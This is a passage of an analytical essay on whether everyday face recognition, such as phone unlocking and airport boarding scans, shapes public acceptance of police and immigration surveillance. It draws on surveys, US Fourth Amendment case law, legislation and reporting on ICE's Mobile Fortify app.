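*Did you know this camera tracks your mood?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2021) studied repeated exposure over a much shorter period. Between May and November 2019, 123 people in Pittsburgh installed an app that tracked their location for ten days. When they visited a shop, gym or bus stop, the app described a way that cameras there might analyse them, and asked how comfortable they were with it and whether they would allow it. The researchers collected answers to 2,328 scenarios. Because people were judging places they had visited, their answers should be more realistic than in an ordinary questionnaire.

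The purpose of the surveillance mattered most. Participants would have allowed ordinary surveillance cameras, without any analysis, in close to 70 per cent of cases, but software that rates employees' productivity in barely 20 per cent. Detecting petty crime without identifying anyone met no significantly greater resistance than the ordinary camera, but identifying known criminals did. Letting people show their face instead of a card at a gym or library, which is about as close as a camera in a public place can get to unlocking a phone, had 5.5 times the odds of refusal of an ordinary camera.

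Refusals rose slightly over the ten days, whereas they should have fallen if familiarity bred acceptance. At the end, 60 per cent of participants said the study had made them more aware of what face recognition could do. One participant said that by the last three or four days the answer to some scenarios was "consistently no". Some became more accepting, including one who started out very uncomfortable and came to think the technology could be helpful if there were safeguards.

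People did get used to face recognition in that they became less surprised by it, and many lost interest in being told about the cameras. Before the study, 51 per cent wanted a notification every time they came within range of face recognition, and by the end 44 per cent of that group wanted fewer. One participant wrote of having become "desensitized to the practice". People may have refused more often while wanting fewer notifications because notifications are annoying, as another participant pointed out, and refusing a hypothetical camera takes no effort. This explanation is simpler than resignation, although the pattern looks a bit like that too.

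Participants were getting used to descriptions of face recognition, which is more like reading the news than unlocking a phone. Some of the descriptions were alarming, such as health insurers predicting illness from people's faces. In *Facial Recognition* (2021), a companion paper on the same ten days, Zhang, Feng and Sadeh list the worries that came up, including mistakes, bias and the "dragnet effect" of having such cameras everywhere. A phone that works well gives its owner no reason to think about these problems. The study therefore provides little evidence about what happens when people use the technology without thinking about it.

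### Americans and police use

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked nationally representative samples specifically about police use of facial recognition. *More Than Half of U.S. Adults Trust Law Enforcement to Use Facial...* reports the 2019 results, and *AI and Human Enhancement*, published in March 2022, reports the later ones. VentureBeat's *Some segments of the public support facial recognition use by police* gives the second survey's date and sample size.

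| | June 2019 | November 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 4,272 adults | 10,260 adults |
| Question | Is it acceptable for police to use face recognition to assess security threats in public spaces? | Would widespread police use be a good or bad idea for society? |
| In favour | 59% | 46% |
| Against | 15% | 27% |
| Had heard a lot | 25%, about face recognition | 21%, about police use of it |
| How those people differed | More likely to think it very effective | More likely to call police use a bad idea |

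Support did not necessarily fall by 13 points. "Security threats" gives people a reason to say yes, and "widespread" gives them a reason to hesitate. Wording and setting made a larger difference than that within the 2021 survey alone, in which 63 per cent thought it acceptable for police to scan people entering a concert and 31 per cent thought it acceptable to scan people walking down the street. (The British government commissioned a survey in January 2025 partly because earlier ones had not separated the different police uses, as the Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* explains.)

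In the last row of the table, knowing more about face recognition went with a better opinion of it in 2019 and a worse one in 2021, but the two surveys measured different kinds of knowledge. People who had heard a lot about face recognition in 2019 could have heard about its use in phones, airports or photo albums, and they were judging whether it can identify people accurately. Of these people, 40 per cent thought it very effective at this, against 18 per cent of those who had heard only a little. People who think face recognition works very well may oppose police use of it for that reason.

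The news people hear about police use of face recognition is more often bad. By early 2022 American reporters had covered at least three wrongful arrests, all of Black men, and federal agencies had run face searches on pictures of the protests after George Floyd's murder. Stories like these may have turned some people against the practice, but people who already opposed it are also more likely to follow such stories.

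Age and education probably explain part of the pattern too. In 2019, younger adults and graduates were somewhat more likely to have heard a lot about face recognition. In 2021, adults under 50 and people with education beyond high school were less likely than older and less educated adults to call police use a good idea. If these groups had also heard more about police use, well-informed people would be more hostile to it on average, even without the information changing anyone's mind.

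Mesch and Lam (2025), in *Public perceptions about the police's use of facial recognition technologies*, reanalysed Pew data on 5,307 Americans. They found that familiarity with the technology and concern for privacy were critical for explaining both the benefits and the harms that people expected from police use. This familiarity is not necessarily the kind that comes from owning a phone, since Pew's two reports describe how much people had heard or read about face recognition, not whether they used it.

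Age differences do not fit easily with the idea that using face recognition on phones makes people more accepting of surveillance. CivicScience found that trust in face recognition declines with age, so younger people are more relaxed about consumer uses. But in Pew's 2019 survey, only 42 per cent of people under 30 accepted police use against security threats, compared with 76 per cent of those aged 65 and over.

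Phones may still have an effect. Young Americans also think less well of the police in general, and they might have been even more opposed without face unlock. But any effect of consumer use has been too weak to outweigh other differences between the generations, which matters for predicting what the public will tolerate.

Pew's later survey also suggests that some consumer uses may not count as friendly. In it, 57 per cent of Americans opposed social media sites automatically identifying people in photos, about twice the share who thought police use was a bad idea. Facebook announced the end of its tagging feature that month, which may have affected some answers. Still, more people favoured police use than opposed it, and a tagging feature that most people disliked is unlikely to explain that support.

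### Does support depend on believing that it works?

In all four countries in the survey, people who considered face recognition more reliable than the alternatives had about twice the odds, or more, of giving a more accepting answer. This is consistent with the idea that people trust police systems because their phones work, but people may also call a technology reliable because they already like it.

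*Public Perceptions Can Guide Regulation of Public Facial Recognition* (Kugler, 2023) found that Americans in its studies were generally comfortable with the government using face recognition to investigate serious crimes or secure airports and schools, but often uncomfortable with casual use in streets and parks. In one study, Kugler first gave participants negative information about the technology's accuracy, and they were still very comfortable with targeted uses. Their support therefore seems to have depended more on what the government wanted to use the technology for than on a belief that it was accurate.

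That makes it less likely that phones build support for police use of face recognition by showing people how well it works. Years of unlocking a phone with a face could still make the idea of being scanned seem less strange.

### A better test

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of attitudes to AI and found that nearly 60 per cent relied on surveys and 12.4 per cent on survey experiments. Experiments on face unlock are difficult because researchers cannot easily assign people at random to use a particular phone for several years.

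Apple's product schedule comes fairly close to assigning Face ID at random. From autumn 2018 all the company's new flagship phones had it, and many owners replace a phone when it breaks or a contract runs out. Someone whose contract ended in summer 2017 would typically have bought a phone with a fingerprint reader, and someone whose contract ended a year and a half later would have bought one with Face ID. The two are unlikely to differ much in how they feel about the police. With a panel survey that had recorded people's phone models, contract dates and views on police face recognition from 2017 onwards, researchers could compare the two groups over the next two years.

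The comparison should group people by the date their contract ended, regardless of which phone they then bought, because people who dislike face recognition could pick a different model. If Face ID raised support for police use from 50 to 53 per cent, researchers would need about 4,400 iPhone owners in each group to have a good chance of detecting the change, and more if some of them didn't buy the expected phone. The samples in which Mecke and colleagues found almost no change were about a hundredth of that size.

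## How consumer use enters the law on surveillance

A popular product can change what the police may do, although surveys have not shown that unlocking a phone with a face changes anyone's view of police cameras. American judges decide which kinds of surveillance need a warrant partly by asking how much privacy people expect and which devices the public uses. Legislators have also written restrictions on face recognition so that people can keep using phones that unlock with it.

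### From a phone booth to a thermal camera

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and with few exceptions police need a judge's warrant to search a home. If their conduct doesn't count as a "search", the amendment doesn't apply and they need no warrant.

Well into the twentieth century, judges tied the definition of a search to trespass. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), investigators had listened to a man's calls through a device on the outside of a telephone booth. The Supreme Court ruled that this was a search even though they had not entered the booth. Justice John Marshall Harlan set out the two-part test that courts have used ever since in a separate opinion, excerpted by the National Constitution Center. The person must actually have expected privacy, and the expectation must be one "that society is prepared to recognize as 'reasonable'".

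The second part of the test makes ordinary habits relevant. In a 1986 case, police in an aircraft at 1,000 feet had spotted marijuana that a man was growing behind a fence. The Court ruled that, because private and commercial flights were routine, he could not reasonably expect the plants to go unseen from the air. Air travel had reduced the privacy a fence could protect, although nobody had asked passengers whether they accepted police surveillance.

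The U.S. Supreme Court's *Kyllo v. United States* (2001) applied the same idea to a gadget. Early one morning in January 1992, a federal agent sat in a car across the street from Danny Kyllo's home in Oregon and pointed a thermal imager at it. The garage roof and a side wall were unusually hot, which suggested lamps for growing marijuana. With tips and electricity bills as further evidence, agents got a warrant and found more than 100 plants. By five votes to four, the Court held that the scan had itself been a search. Justice Antonin Scalia's rule for the majority has four conditions. Police conduct a search when they

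- use technology that enhances the senses
- to learn something about the inside of a home
- that they could not otherwise have learned without physically entering,
- at least where the technology is "not in general public use".

Suppose thermal cameras become cheap and millions of people buy them to find draughts. The first three conditions still hold, but the fourth fails. Scalia's rule then no longer settles the case, and a judge has to return to *Katz* and ask whether people can reasonably expect the heat of their walls to stay private when half the street owns a thermal camera. If the judge reasons as the Court did about aircraft, the answer may well be no. Consumer sales alone would then have allowed the police to scan the house without a warrant.

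Police might still need a warrant to use a popular device, because the words "at least where" leave that possibility open. Scalia also wrote that the rule was meant to preserve the privacy people had when the amendment was adopted, which doesn't depend on how many devices have been sold since. In a footnote, the majority attributed the criterion to the Court's earlier rulings and declined to reconsider it, since thermal imaging was plainly not routine.

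Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, called the criterion "somewhat perverse", because the threat to privacy grows as intrusive equipment becomes easier to get. He also objected that nobody could tell how much use was enough. The models described in the case totaled roughly 10,000 to 12,000 units, and anyone could rent one by telephone, but the majority considered that too few. By comparison, Ring sold more than 1.4 million devices in 2020, according to Hartzog and colleagues.

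### Police using a popular device, and police searching one

Courts have only partly accepted this reasoning. In *United States v. Tuggle* (2021), a federal appeals court ruled that investigators did not need a warrant to watch the outside of a house for about 18 months through cameras on utility poles. The judges relied partly on the public's widespread use of such cameras.

The Supreme Court has protected the privacy of mobile phones even though almost everyone has one. In *Riley v. California* (2014), it ruled unanimously that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they arrest. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it extended the Fourth Amendment to records of where a phone has been. In *Kyllo*, police used a device to observe someone, which would have seemed more ordinary if the public commonly used that device. In *Riley*, the phone was the thing being searched,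 and because phones are so common, letting police search them freely would expose almost everyone.

The legal scholar Orin Kerr argues more generally that when a new technology threatens to give the police much more power, or much less, judges adjust the level of protection to restore the old balance. Hartzog and colleagues dispute this explanation, but *Carpenter* fits it well. If Kerr is right, a popular technology can lead to stricter rules for the police if judges notice how much it would otherwise help them.

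The police hardly need an argument from consumer use to justify cameras in the street, because courts generally treat faces as public, as Kugler notes, citing a 1973 Supreme Court decision. In 1973 no software could reliably name a stranger from a photograph, so a face in the street was public but usually anonymous. Hartzog and Selinger call this protection "obscurity", meaning that people are protected because identifying them takes too much effort.

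If the Court ever made an exception for face recognition, as it did for phone location records, lawyers would probably argue about whether the technology is in general public use. The answer would depend on how they described the technology. Millions of people own a phone that recognises a face, but the phone only verifies that the face is its owner's, and very few people can check a crowd against a watchlist. A judge who compared like with like would not count Face ID. PimEyes, a website where people can look up a stranger's face, would better support the police's case because it lets the public identify people.

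*Social Norms in Fourth Amendment Law* finds that courts faced with new surveillance technology often wait until the relevant social norms become clear. Waiting can itself affect those norms, because companies go on selling their products in the meantime, and their customers help determine what a judge will later regard as normal.

### The argument from small intrusions

This worry is central to the article in which Hartzog, Evan Selinger and Johanna Gunawan introduced "privacy nicks". A nick is a use of technology that makes more information about people known or used but carries little or no immediate risk of harm, while a "chop" carries a significant and unreasonable risk. Using PimEyes to stalk a stranger is a chop, whereas a summer camp commits a nick when it uses face recognition to find each child in the day's photographs for parents to see. In the article, Face ID barely counts as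 an intrusion at first because the data stay on the phone, but it becomes more worrying when Apple makes it standard and people have their faces scanned every day.

Hartzog and colleagues argue that judges and lawmakers set the limits of surveillance by what people currently expect. Small intrusions fall below those limits because courts usually want proof of substantial harm, tend to assume that people give up their privacy when they go out in public or agree to a company's terms, and look at each intrusion separately. As small intrusions accumulate, people get used to them and expect less privacy. They then resist the next larger intrusion less, and once they accept it, it becomes the starting point for later ones. Hartzog and colleagues conclude that under a test based on expectations, "[i]n the long term, surveillance will win."

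*Katz* supports the first step, and many rulings support the second. In 1988, for example, the Supreme Court held that people who put their rubbish out on the kerb had exposed it to the public, so police could search it. The claim that people get used to small losses of privacy, and then expect less privacy from the state, is empirical, and there is much less evidence for it.

The article takes much of its psychology from Selinger's earlier essay with Hyo Joo Rhee, which distinguishes two ways of getting used to surveillance. In one, people find cameras so commonplace that they stop thinking about them. In the other, which matters more for attitude transfer, people come to see surveillance as acceptable or even desirable because it is routine. Several findings make this plausible. People tend to like things more after repeated exposure. In experiments by Adam Bear and Joshua Knobe, people's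 sense of what is normal depended on both how common and how good something was, so a practice might come to seem more proper just by spreading. People who feel stuck with a service they distrust, such as Facebook, may also persuade themselves that it isn't so bad.

None of this measures whether a consumer product changes anyone's view of the police. Hartzog and colleagues acknowledge that it remains uncertain whether the favourable kind of normalisation exists, how widespread it is and whether it carries over from one context to another. They say only that getting used to verification through Face ID "might psychologically predispose people" to accept identification. One study they cite for the effect of familiarity, Buckley and Nurse's survey, found no significant correlation between using a biometric technology and being comfortable with it.

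They answer that the right studies would have to follow people for years, and that if the law changes only after those studies are finished, it may be too late. That is a fair argument for caution, but it doesn't justify how confidently they say elsewhere that the loss of privacy is inevitable unless the law changes.

The article also describes how surveillance can expand without people changing their minds about it, an argument it takes from the legal scholar Eugene Volokh. A town installs street cameras under strict rules, with the support of some residents who oppose face recognition. Years later, adding face recognition software to the cameras costs almost nothing. The same residents still oppose it, but they can no longer object to the expense, which was one of their best arguments. This is the stronger part of the case, because software does get cheaper and towns rarely take their cameras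 down. The argument does not depend on residents having used face recognition on their phones.

### Whether expectations fall

The best evidence against the argument comes from Kugler and Strahilevitz (2017). *The Myth of Fourth Amendment Circularity* tests the old complaint that the *Katz* test is circular. According to this complaint, people expect whatever privacy the courts have granted them, so judges who consult public expectations are only consulting their own earlier rulings.

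*Riley* offered a good test of whether a court ruling changes people's expectations of privacy, because it was clear, surprising and widely reported. Researchers surveyed samples of Americans, weighted to match the census, just before the decision, just after it, a year later and two years later. Immediately after the decision, people expected slightly more privacy in the contents of their phones. This change appeared only among the 40 per cent who had heard of the decision, and answers to related questions didn't change. A year later, the effect was gone.

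The study is strong evidence against a loop between courts and the public, but only indirect evidence against the effect of habit. A landmark ruling did not shift expectations for as long as a year, so they are evidently more stubborn than most legal scholars had assumed. But the ruling was a single piece of news that most people in the sample had missed, and it required nothing of them, whereas people unlock their phones many times a day. The last survey is slightly stronger evidence against the theory of Hartzog and colleagues. Americans used their phones as much as ever during those two years, so under the theory their expectations should have been slipping, but they ended up where they had started. Two years may be too short for the decline to show.

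In *Katz's Imperfect Circle*, Jacobi and Jaeger (2025) found that participants were significantly more likely to believe in a particular privacy right if they read that a majority of others believed in it than if they read that a minority did. Legal precedent and government action made little difference, with one exception. The sample was small, at 118 American adults recruited online, according to a 2024 presentation of the research under the same title.

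This suggests one way consumer products could affect acceptance of surveillance. Someone who sees a camera on every front door may conclude that the neighbours don't mind being filmed, and stop minding too. The experiment didn't test this, because it told participants what others thought instead of letting them infer it from what others had bought. Jacobi and Jaeger also found that people consider police use of new technologies especially intrusive. People may object less to a technology as it ages, but newer surveillance tools also tend to be more powerful, and that alone could explain the result.

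They think the larger problem is that judges are likely to mistake their own expectations for society's. Judges could check their assumptions against more than thirty years of surveys of Americans about privacy and police searches. Scott-Hayward and Fradella (2025) examined how lawyers present this research in briefs and how courts respond to it, and found that few courts have embraced it. A judge who has unlocked a phone by face for years may therefore decide, without any survey evidence, that society has got used to face recognition. In that case, a friendly application would have weakened the law through the habits of a few hundred judges, without changing anyone else's opinion.

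In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court imagined the government announcing on television that it would enter any home without a warrant. People would then stop expecting privacy at home. The Court said that judges should disregard expectations "conditioned" in this way and ask what people are entitled to expect. That example involved a government acting in bad faith. It is harder to say whether a decade of pleasant experiences with a phone counts as conditioning, because the owners chose the phone and mostly like it.

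### Laws that make room for phones

The influence of consumer products is easier to see in legislation. San Francisco banned its own departments from using face recognition in May 2019. The ban turned out to cover city employees' work iPhones, because they came with Face ID, so the city amended it before the end of the year. The amendment let departments keep such phones if they needed them and had no practical alternative, but employees still had to unlock them with a passcode.

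This narrow concession allowed the city to own a device with face recognition but not to use the feature, and it gave the police no new power to search for faces. It could have been made without anyone becoming more accepting of the technology, because Apple had built face recognition into a standard product and a rule against owning it had become impractical.

The European Union's AI Act distinguishes biometric verification from remote biometric identification. Article 3 defines verification as a one-to-one comparison, which includes unlocking a phone. It defines remote identification as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing them with a database. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 has banned police from using remote identification live in public places, with exceptions for purposes such as finding missing people, preventing an imminent terrorist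 attack and locating suspects in listed serious crimes. Annex III, which lists high-risk systems, includes remote identification but leaves out verification that only confirms that people are who they claim to be.

AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns against biometric surveillance, makes the same distinction between phones and cameras. It criticises the Act for exempting military and national-security uses entirely and for letting the police search recordings after the event on the mere suspicion of a criminal offence. The Act's sharp distinction between live and later searches may also matter little to the public. The Americans in Kugler's studies saw hardly any difference between identifying a suspect from a stored image and looking for the suspect on live cameras.

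The Act also prohibits building face databases by collecting pictures from the internet, as AlgorithmWatch's *Face recognition as a Trojan horse* (2025) points out. Successive German governments have nevertheless worked on legalising online face searches, and the interior ministry wants the migration office to compare photographs of asylum seekers with pictures found online. Such searches would need the kind of database the Act forbids, including people's family photographs and selfies. An exemption for phones does not make these searches possible, so narrowing it would not prevent them.

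Illinois took the opposite approach to San Francisco. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires private companies to inform people in writing and get their written consent before collecting their face scans or fingerprints. People can sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one, and Facebook paid $650 million after users sued over its photo tagging. The law exempts state and local agencies, so it doesn't limit face searches by police departments.

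Illinois passed its law two years before Facebook introduced face recognition and nine years before Face ID. At the time, hardly any voters used a face-recognition product that a law could take away. Lawmakers who take up the subject now have to consider millions of satisfied users as well as lobbying by companies.

Whether an exemption for phones is harmless depends partly on whether phones change attitudes. If Hartzog is right that even benign uses start to normalise face recognition, a law that exempts them protects uses that will undermine it. Phone owners would otherwise be the largest group with a reason to fight over how the law treats face recognition, but the exemption lets most of them ignore the subject. It also makes strict rules for the police easier to pass, because a council that tried to ban Face ID as well would probably end up with no restrictions at all.

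Exempting phones is sensible on the present evidence. A phone scans its owner at the owner's request, and nobody has shown that this makes people more willing to accept watchlists. But if a legislature exempts all "verification" because voters like their phones, it also exempts passport kiosks at borders, which travellers may find hard to refuse.

Lawmakers could avoid this by exempting systems that people set up for themselves and whose data never leave the device. Kugler's proposal, which borrows from American wiretap law, would instead regulate government use by its purpose. Police would need a warrant and would have to be investigating a serious crime. Other agencies could use face recognition for narrow, targeted purposes or in places that already restrict entry, such as airports.

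## Airport face scans and their reuse by immigration agents

Many Americans let their government scan their faces at airports, usually to save time. The Department of Homeland Security includes Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which checks people who cross the border; the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers before they fly; and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which finds and deports people inside the country. Because all three belong to one department, a photograph can move from a friendly application to a coercive use without anyone selling it or copying it from a website.

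### How the airport scan works

For an international flight, CBP's matching system, the Traveler Verification Service, assembles a gallery of the government's existing photographs of the people on the passenger list, such as passport and visa pictures. A camera at the gate photographs each passenger, and the service looks for the same face in that gallery. Biometric Update's *CBP biometric exit blurs lines between convenience and surveillance* explains that airlines often supply the cameras, on stands or built into the gates, while the matching happens in the cloud. The service identifies each passenger from among only the few hundred people expected on the plane. TSA's checkpoint machines usually do a one-to-one check of the passenger against the photograph on their identity card.

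Face scans let passengers spend less time getting out documents and let airlines board planes faster. US citizens may decline the scan and ask for a manual document check. Most foreigners cannot decline, because a rule in force since December 2025 lets CBP photograph them whenever they enter or leave the country. TSA says it deletes citizens' pictures after 24 hours, according to the American Civil Liberties Union of Wisconsin.

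When the ACLU first described the Traveler Verification Service, CBP was running it in six airports and planned to scan everyone leaving on an international flight. By 2025 many airports had cameras at their gates, and TSA was introducing its own. Morning Consult's *Americans Have Grown More Comfortable With Facial Recognition Tech* (2025) describes a fight in Congress over the TSA rollout, in which Democrats and conservative privacy advocates wanted mild limits and airlines and the Trump administration opposed them.

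### Mobile Fortify

404 Media's *ICE Is Using a New Facial Recognition App to Identify People* (June 2025) quoted leaked ICE emails about a phone app called Mobile Fortify. An agent points the phone at an unknown person, and the app tries to find their name. According to one email, the app uses the Traveler Verification Service and a separate gallery of people about whom CBP holds "derogatory information".

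Two of the department's internal privacy forms agree with the emails, which leaves little doubt that agents on the street use the airport system. CBP and ICE wrote one form for Mobile Fortify in February 2025, and Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* summarises it. The photograph an agent takes goes to the airport system, the Traveler Verification Service (TVS). If that finds no match, the agent can photograph the person's fingerprints and search the department's main biometric database. The other form covers a version for local police, and 404 Media's *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (2026) quotes its statement that officers will use the app to "confirm that they are a match to CBP TVS".

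It is less certain which pictures they search. 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images* describes user manuals that give the total as 200 million. The form for local police mentions more than 250 million records from Homeland Security and the State Department's visa files. Just Futures Law (2026), an immigrants' rights group, adds that the app "apparently" searches photographs from the Trusted Traveler programmes, such as Global Entry, whose members give the government their details in return for shorter queues. Some accounts also list FBI records and state driving licences, but a few of these databases may only supply details about a person after the face search has produced a name.

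The picture taken at the gate may never reach an ICE agent if the passenger is a citizen and the government deletes it as promised. But immigration agents have also used the airport's matching service, along with photographs that people provided to get a visa or, apparently, a faster queue. Refusing the camera at the gate therefore gives a traveller little protection on the street, because the older photographs remain on file.

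ICE does not let people refuse the street scan either. The February form, quoted in Reason's *Don't Want ICE To Scan Your Face?* (2025), says the agency "does not provide the opportunity for individuals to decline or consent". The department keeps each new photograph for 15 years, including those of citizens and of people whose faces match no record.

Koops would probably call this function creep, because the department changed what the system does while treating it on paper as the same system. In the *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify* (2025), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and other civil-liberties groups complained that ICE had not done a full privacy assessment of the app. According to Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement*, ICE's privacy office relied on existing paperwork for the local-police version,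 including the assessment written for the travellers' system, and marked it "sufficient currently". This allowed ICE to treat a deputy's photograph of a stranger at a traffic stop as traveller verification.

WIRED reported that ICE had used Mobile Fortify about 100,000 times by February 2026. A few months later, an ICE official told a conference that the figure had passed 200,000. More than 1,200 state and local agencies have agreed to help enforce immigration law and could receive the app's other version. NPR's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* reported in June 2026 that some already had it, though 404 Media reported that it was unclear whether or when the department would roll it out.

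### Why a match means less on the street

The arithmetic of long lists works strongly against the app. Suppose, as before, that one in every million comparisons between different people produces a false match. One search at a gate with 300 passengers, and one search by an agent, would then produce on average

300 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.0003 false matches

250,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 250 false matches

A much stricter threshold would reduce the second number, but the system would miss more true matches. The agent's picture is also likely to be worse than the airport's, because travellers stop and face a fixed camera, while people in the street may be moving or looking away.

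The consequences of a mistake differ even more. If the gate camera fails, someone looks at the passenger's passport. ICE has told lawmakers that a match from a street scan is a "definitive" determination of immigration status and that agents should trust it over a birth certificate, according to 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*. The article also describes a CBP official's testimony about a raid in Oregon, where officers scanned a detained woman and the app returned two different names, both wrong.

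The department has disclosed that it started using the app before finishing its safeguards. Its public list of AI systems showed that an independent review, ongoing monitoring and an appeal process were still in progress, according to Biometric Update. When reporters asked in October 2025 about face recognition on the street, the department said it would not "confirm or deny" its methods, although CBP had confirmed that agents were using the app.

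### Courts and Congress

Illinois and Chicago sued the department in January 2026 over its whole immigration operation in the area. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP’s expanding biometric visual surveillance dragnet* reports that they also challenged Mobile Fortify, arguing that 15-year storage creates a biometric register of people inside the country without warrants or consent. By May, both sides had filed arguments on whether the judge should dismiss the case, according to the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security*.

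A second lawsuit involves the airport directly. EPIC filed its *Complaint* (2026) in July with three citizens who had watched immigration agents at work. It alleges that the department secretly collects records on such observers. One of them, Nicole Cleland, says a Border Patrol agent got out of his car and told her that he had "facial recognition". The complaint alleges that the department then retaliated against observers, including by cancelling their Trusted Traveler status.

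The department monitors Trusted Travelers through a database called the Automated Targeting System, which also stores photographs from the local-police app. The court has not ruled on these allegations, and they don't establish that a face scan led to any particular cancellation. If they are true, the department has used a popular convenience to punish people for watching its agents. In *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*, Kimery (2026) found in court records from a similar case in Maine that data ICE holds on people can be used in border screening.

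Two other rulings limit agents or police but don't decide whether the department may search travel photographs to identify people on the street. In October 2026 a federal judge ordered immigration agents in and around Los Angeles to have reasonable suspicion before they detain anyone, which should also give them fewer occasions to scan faces. *Judge blocks ICE racial profiling stops in California* (Matthews, 2026) reports that the order exempts ports of entry and that the government has appealed. In November a federal judge in Kentucky let a man sue a local detective who allegedly arrested him for cheque fraud based on a face match alone. *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (ID Tech, 2026) quotes the judge's view that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". That view would be hard to reconcile with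 ICE's instruction to treat matches as definitive, but other courts don't have to follow the ruling.

Nine Democratic senators asked ICE in September 2025 to stop using Mobile Fortify. Six Democratic lawmakers later proposed a bill that would restrict the app and abolish its version for local police.

### What people accept, and where

The three surveys in *What Does the Public Think About Government Use of Facial Recognition?* (Kugler 2024) are the best evidence on whether people who accept the airport scan also accept scans elsewhere. In October 2022, 958 American adults, recruited to match the census, rated fifteen government uses of face recognition. They saw the uses one at a time, in random order, each presented as a short story with a stated purpose. The percentages who were somewhat or very comfortable with ten of these uses appear here.

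| Use | Comfortable (%) |
|---|---|
| Searching a city's cameras for a missing child | 81.5 |
| Identifying a murder suspect | 78.3 |
| Verifying identities at airport customs | 77.8 |
| Searching an airport for known threats | 77.6 |
| Searching a city's cameras for a car thief | 68.5 |
| Checking in patients at a public hospital | 58.7 |
| Searching a marathon crowd for people with warrants | 53.9 |
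| Fining jaywalkers | 41.2 |
| Identifying people at a political rally | 38.8 |
| Identifying the audience of a show in a park, to ask for donations | 37.2 |

At least 40 per cent of the sample must have been comfortable with the customs check but not with the cameras in the park, even though the park cameras led to nothing worse than junk mail. Many people therefore accept face recognition in one place and reject it in another. Pew's respondents made a similar distinction between concert entrances and streets. Other things besides location mattered to Kugler's respondents, however, since large majorities accepted searching a whole city for one child or one thief.

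The same data also partly support the opposite view. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely a set of answers go together, was 0.925 for the fifteen ratings. That implies an average correlation of about 0.45 between the ratings of any two uses, so people who were relatively comfortable with the airport scan tended to be relatively comfortable with the other uses too. Attitude transfer would produce this pattern, but so would a general trust in authority. Kugler found that people who scored high on willingness to submit to authority were considerably more comfortable with face recognition.

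Participants also chose how they would prove their identity on returning from abroad. They could use a face-scanning terminal with no queue or have an officer compare their face with their passport. Kugler told a random half that the officer's queue was 25 minutes long and the other half that there was none. Three-quarters chose the terminal when the officer's queue was long, and slightly more than half did when there was no queue. So roughly a fifth of people or more would accept the scan to save time but would otherwise choose the officer. A quarter said they would rather wait the 25 minutes than be scanned, although people may overestimate how much trouble they would take to protect their privacy.

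Only about a third chose face recognition for hospital check-in or for filing taxes online. Kugler observes that customs had used it for some time, while people seldom encountered it in the other two settings. If familiarity explains the difference, its effect did not extend even from airports to hospitals, so it seems less likely to extend to ICE agents scanning faces in a car park. Another explanation is that a customs officer would examine the traveller's face anyway, so the scan requires nothing extra of the traveller.

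In the second survey, of 608 people in January 2023, some participants read that the technology was highly accurate and others read about its errors. Those who read about errors were modestly less comfortable with all five uses they rated, including the airport search. A smooth airport scan could raise support for other uses a little by making the technology look reliable.

In the third survey, 642 people rated three ways for a detective to use face recognition on a suspect. On a scale from 1 to 4, average comfort was 2.94 for identifying the suspect from a picture and 2.83 for mapping the suspect's movements over the past week. People seem to react much more to the purpose of a search than to its reach. They might therefore be slow to object when a system built for one flight's passengers starts searching 250 million records, if the stated purpose sounds reasonable.

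A more recent Morning Consult poll of 2,202 registered voters, taken in late August 2025, found that 48 per cent supported face recognition in general, up from 42 per cent in June 2019. With about 2,000 people in each poll, chance would not normally produce a six-point change. Government uses drew the most approval, with majorities supporting face recognition by TSA, national security agencies and law enforcement. A majority also approved of its use on phones, but only 37 per cent approved of its use by social media companies.

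Acceptance rose while face scans were spreading through airports and phones. The groups with the largest increases included white and richer voters, who Morning Consult's analyst thinks are perhaps the most likely to encounter the scans in airport security lines. That fits the familiarity explanation, but the poll did not compare people who had been through a scan with people who hadn't. Richer white voters may also have less reason to fear a mistaken arrest. Republicans' lead over Democrats in support grew from 6 points to 12, probably more because of politics than because of flying.

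The poll doesn't justify Morning Consult's further suggestion that public opinion favors those promoting face recognition, including an administration using it for immigration enforcement. It asked about institutions, not situations, so a voter who approved of "law enforcement" could have been thinking of a detective with a picture of a murderer. It also took place two months before CBP confirmed that agents were using Mobile Fortify on the street, and Kugler's surveys came years earlier. None of Kugler's stories involved immigration agents. The closest is probably the search of the marathon crowd, which barely half accepted even though its targets were people with outstanding warrants.

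This evidence suggests that people judge face scans at the airport and on the street largely separately, though those who like one use are more likely to accept another. A better test would ask the same people about the boarding gate scan and the Mobile Fortify app, after telling a random half that the two share a matching system. If that half were less comfortable with the gate scan than the other half, the app would be hurting the airport scan's reputation, much as police use may have hurt the reputation of photo tagging. Some members of Congress already treat the two settings differently and have proposed bills that would sharply limit mobile face scans everywhere except at ports of entry.

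## Face payment and social credit in China

In September 2017, a KFC restaurant in Hangzhou began letting customers pay by looking at a screen and entering a phone number as an extra check. The service came from Alipay, a payment company linked to the online retailer Alibaba. Alipay and its rival WeChat Pay later supplied face-scanning terminals to other shops. China Briefing's *China's Tightened Facial Recognition Regulations* (2025) describes face recognition spreading through transport, finance and consumer services.

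Kostka and colleagues surveyed four countries in 2019, and more than 78 per cent of their Chinese respondents had come across face recognition on a smartphone. Steinacker and colleagues report that 65 per cent of the Chinese sample thought the technology increased convenience and only 27 per cent thought it increased surveillance. In each of the other countries, more than half expected more surveillance.

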